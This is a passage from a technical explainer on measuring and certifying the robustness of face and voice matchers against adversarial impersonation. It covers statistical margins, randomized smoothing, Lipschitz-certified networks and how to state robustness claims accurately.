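A single success raises the requirement. To support a rate below 0.1% after one success, the experimenter needs about 4,700 attacks instead of 3,000.

Attacks on the same people are not fully independent. Someone whose photographs all produce similar embeddings may be easy to impersonate every time. Suppose a laboratory runs 30 attacks on each of 100 victims, and the results for the same victim have a correlation of 0.1. The 3,000 attacks then carry about as much information as

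3,000 / (1 + 29 × 0.1) ≈ 770

independent ones, and a result without a success supports a rate below 0.4%, not 0.1%. Mahmoudifar's test photographs show only 76 people, so the true margin of error is probably wider than five points. Restarts don't add to the sample either, since they are repeated attempts on one pair.

An experimenter can measure a gain more precisely by attacking the same pairs on both models. Suppose PGD succeeds on 165 of 200 pairs before training and 150 after, a gain of 7.5 points. If each model were attacked on different pairs, the margin would be ±8 points, and the gain could be due to chance. If the pairs are the same, and 20 became safe while 5 became vulnerable, the margin is ±5 points. A paper should therefore report how many pairs changed in each direction.

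Computing time is one reason samples are small. Shapira and colleagues used 372 genuine pairs because running all their attack settings took about a day per model on one graphics processor. They give 95% bootstrap intervals, calculated by repeatedly resampling the tested pairs and measuring how much the result varies. A larger test of one important setting would be feasible. At 8.3 seconds per picture, their BoundStyle attack would take about seven hours for 3,000 pairs and three days for 30,000.

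All these margins reflect only chance variation in which pairs were tested. Running a weak attack on more pairs gives a more precise estimate of how often that weak attack succeeds.

### Proving that no perturbation works

Since a failed attack doesn't rule out a successful one, a guarantee has to cover every allowed change to the input. *Lipschitz Thinking* distinguishes verification, which uses a separate algorithm to check a given network for harmful perturbations, from certification, which returns a safe radius for each sample. Complete verification of ReLU networks, a very common type, is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Researchers mostly work on incomplete methods, which leave some cases undecided.

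Zhang and Sun (2025) write in *A Test Suite for Efficient Robustness Evaluation of Face Recognition Systems* that testing these systems with attacks takes considerable effort and expertise. They add that formal analysis, such as measuring how strongly a network can amplify a change in its input, is extremely slow.

Randomized smoothing works with classifiers of any design and size because it doesn't require analysing the network's layers. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the first tight guarantee for this method in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The method has three steps when adapted to a matcher.

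1. Add random noise from a bell curve with standard deviation σ to every value of the submitted sample.
2. Compare the noisy copy with the enrolled sample, and repeat this with many fresh draws of noise.
3. Accept the person if more than half of the noisy copies match.

For a classifier with several classes, *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that certified robustness does not yet imply model security, gives the safe ℓ2 radius as

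r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two most common answers under noise. Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. A matcher has only two answers, so p₂ = 1 − p₁ and the formula becomes r = σ × Φ⁻¹(p₁).

The guarantee holds because a perturbation shifts the cloud of noisy copies, and after a small shift the cloud still overlaps most of the original. In the worst case, the matcher's decision boundary is flat and perpendicular to the shift. If 99% of the copies lie on the correct side of this boundary, it is 2.33σ from the centre of the cloud, so any shorter shift leaves the majority unchanged. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) proves a similar result for scores computed from a network's features. If the average score under noise is S, between 0 and 1, a perturbation of size ‖δ‖ can change Φ⁻¹(S) by at most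 ‖δ‖/σ.

The guaranteed radius is small compared with the noise. On a scale from 0 to 1, noise with σ = 0.25 typically changes each value by about 64 grey levels. If 99% of noisy copies give the same decision, the radius r is 0.58, which is a change of 0.76 grey levels per value when spread evenly over a colour crop of 112 × 112 pixels. For comparison, the Carlini-Wagner attack needs a median ℓ2 change of 0.39 to 0.71 grey levels per value to impersonate someone on Yang and colleagues' undefended networks.

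The method is a poor fit for the ℓ∞ budgets used in most of the experiments. A change of eight grey levels in every value has an ℓ2 norm of 6.1, so guaranteeing robustness to it at 99% agreement would need noise with σ = 2.6, which is 2.6 times the difference between black and white. No network could recognise a face through that much noise.

Nobody can calculate p₁ exactly for a deep network, so the experimenter estimates it from a finite number of noisy copies. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) uses a one-sided confidence bound, so the certificate is true with high probability but not with certainty. If all of 1,000 noisy copies agree, p₁ is above 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 2.46σ. If all of 100,000 agree, the radius grows only to 3.81σ. At this confidence level, about three of 3,000 certificates could be wrong.

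The certificate covers the smoothed matcher, not the original network, so the login system has to process many noisy copies of the sample for each attempt. The network also has to recognise noisy samples, so Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned their speaker network on them. Smoothing also worked well against ℓ∞ attacks in their tests, but the proof covers only ℓ2 attacks.

### Smoothing an embedding

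A matcher can also average the embeddings of the noisy copies and compare this average with the enrolled embedding. *RetrievalGuard* (2022) does this for image search, where the answer is the nearest picture in a database. Its safe radius is

r = 2σ × Φ⁻¹(1/2 + d/(8F))

where F is the greatest possible length of an embedding and d is the margin by which the right answer beats the nearest wrong one. The formula lets the averaged embedding move by at most d/2. If the enrolled embedding has length one, the similarity score can't move further than the averaged embedding does, so d/2 becomes the distance between the score s and the threshold τ. With F = 1, the radius for a matcher is

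r = 2σ × Φ⁻¹(1/2 + |s − τ|/4)

This gives an upper bound on how far the embedding can move, which adversarial training does not. The bound holds if the matcher uses the average without rescaling it to length one.

The bound is weak, however, because it must also hold for networks whose noisy embeddings scatter widely, even if those of the network being certified stay close together. For an impostor pair with s = 0.10 and a threshold of 0.36, r is 0.33σ. With σ = 0.25, that is about 0.11 grey levels per value, a seventh of the radius from smoothing the decision at 99% agreement. *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning* (2022), which derives an ℓ2 certificate for recognising new classes from a few examples, also lists the amount of computation certification needs as an unsolved problem.

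A certificate covers only changes to the data at the point where the system adds the noise. If a face matcher adds it to the finished crop, the guarantee covers changes to the crop but not to the photograph before alignment. *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (2026) shows that adding noise to acoustic features can give impressive numbers that don't apply to the recording itself. The meaning of a radius also depends on volume. If software doubles the volume before adding noise, a radius of 0.2 in the louder recording covers a change of only 0.1 in the original. The paper recommends reporting where the noise enters, how the system sets the volume, any processing after the noise, and the radius both as a raw number and relative to the signal.

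### What certified face matchers have achieved

Paik and colleagues present their 2024 work as the first certified result for face recognition with people outside the training set. Their 1-Lipschitz network needs no noise, and its guarantee holds with certainty. The 22-layer network is a proof of concept, but at an FMR of 0.1% it accepts far more genuine pairs than the adversarially trained networks from Yang and colleagues' library.

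*Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* also attacked these networks with a method that estimates gradients from changes in the output. Impersonation succeeded in 25.5% of attempts on the certified network and in 1.6% to 3.7% on the adversarially trained ones. The successful perturbations on the certified network had an average ℓ2 size of 6.7, which is nearly nine grey levels per value if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The paper considers changes this large well beyond the usual bounds for adversarial examples, and a certificate doesn't rule out successful attacks beyond its radius.

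A certified claim should give the share of pairs that the matcher decides correctly with a certified radius of at least a stated size. For example, a claim could be that at a clean FMR of 0.1%, the matcher is certified to accept 70% of genuine pairs under any ℓ2 change up to 0.5. The claim also needs the corresponding figure for impostor pairs. The certified share is a lower bound, and an attack on the same pairs gives an upper bound. If PGD leaves 78% of the genuine pairs accepted at the same ℓ2 budget, the true figure for this test set lies between 70% and 78%.

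Larger certified matchers may now be possible. *LipNeXt* scales 1-Lipschitz image classifiers to billions of parameters and reports the best clean and certified accuracy so far on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. A face matcher would still need training that separates different people's faces at a strict threshold.

Certificates can cover visible edits if the system adds noise to an image generator's latent code instead of to the pixels. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* does this for classifiers. Shapira and colleagues describe StyleAT's gains as purely empirical and suggest latent-space smoothing as future work.

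### Three claims, rewritten

"The PGD-trained face network withstands larger impersonation perturbations than the undefended one (a median of 10.23 grey levels instead of 1.41), but is less accurate on unaltered LFW pairs (91.3% instead of 99.6%)." This is a sound reading of Yang and colleagues' results because it gives both the gain in robustness and the loss in accuracy. A fuller version would add that the attack was the white-box basic iterative method with 20 steps, under an ℓ∞ budget, and that each threshold was set to maximise accuracy. Crediting the whole difference to adversarial training would require comparing two networks with the same architecture and training data. Applying the claim to a login system would require error rates at a fixed perturbation budget and a clean FMR of 0.01%.

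The evidence supports the claim that "StyleAT raised a ResNet's acceptance rate from 70.8% to 84.3% on 216 genuine LFW pairs under a 30-step white-box BoundStyle attack with β = 2, at a clean FMR of 1%." The 13.5-point gain exceeds its margin of error of about eight points, even when that margin is calculated without accounting for the use of the same pairs in both tests. The claim that "StyleAT protects face matchers against realistic edits" is too broad without impersonation tests, a stricter threshold and more kinds of edit.

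If none of 200 FGSM attempts gets past an adversarially trained voice login, the vendor still can't claim that fewer than one in 1,000 attacks would succeed. If the attempts were independent, the vendor could write: "None of 200 white-box FGSM impersonation attempts succeeded at ε = 0.002, on a scale from −1 to 1, and a clean FMR of 0.01%, so this attack's success rate is probably below 1.5%." Running 3,000 FGSM attempts would fix only the sample size. To support the original claim, the vendor would also need to test PGD with enough steps and restarts, as well as attacks designed around any other defences in the system. The claim would also have to state the perturbation budget, because no matcher can resist an attacker who is free to submit the victim's own recording.
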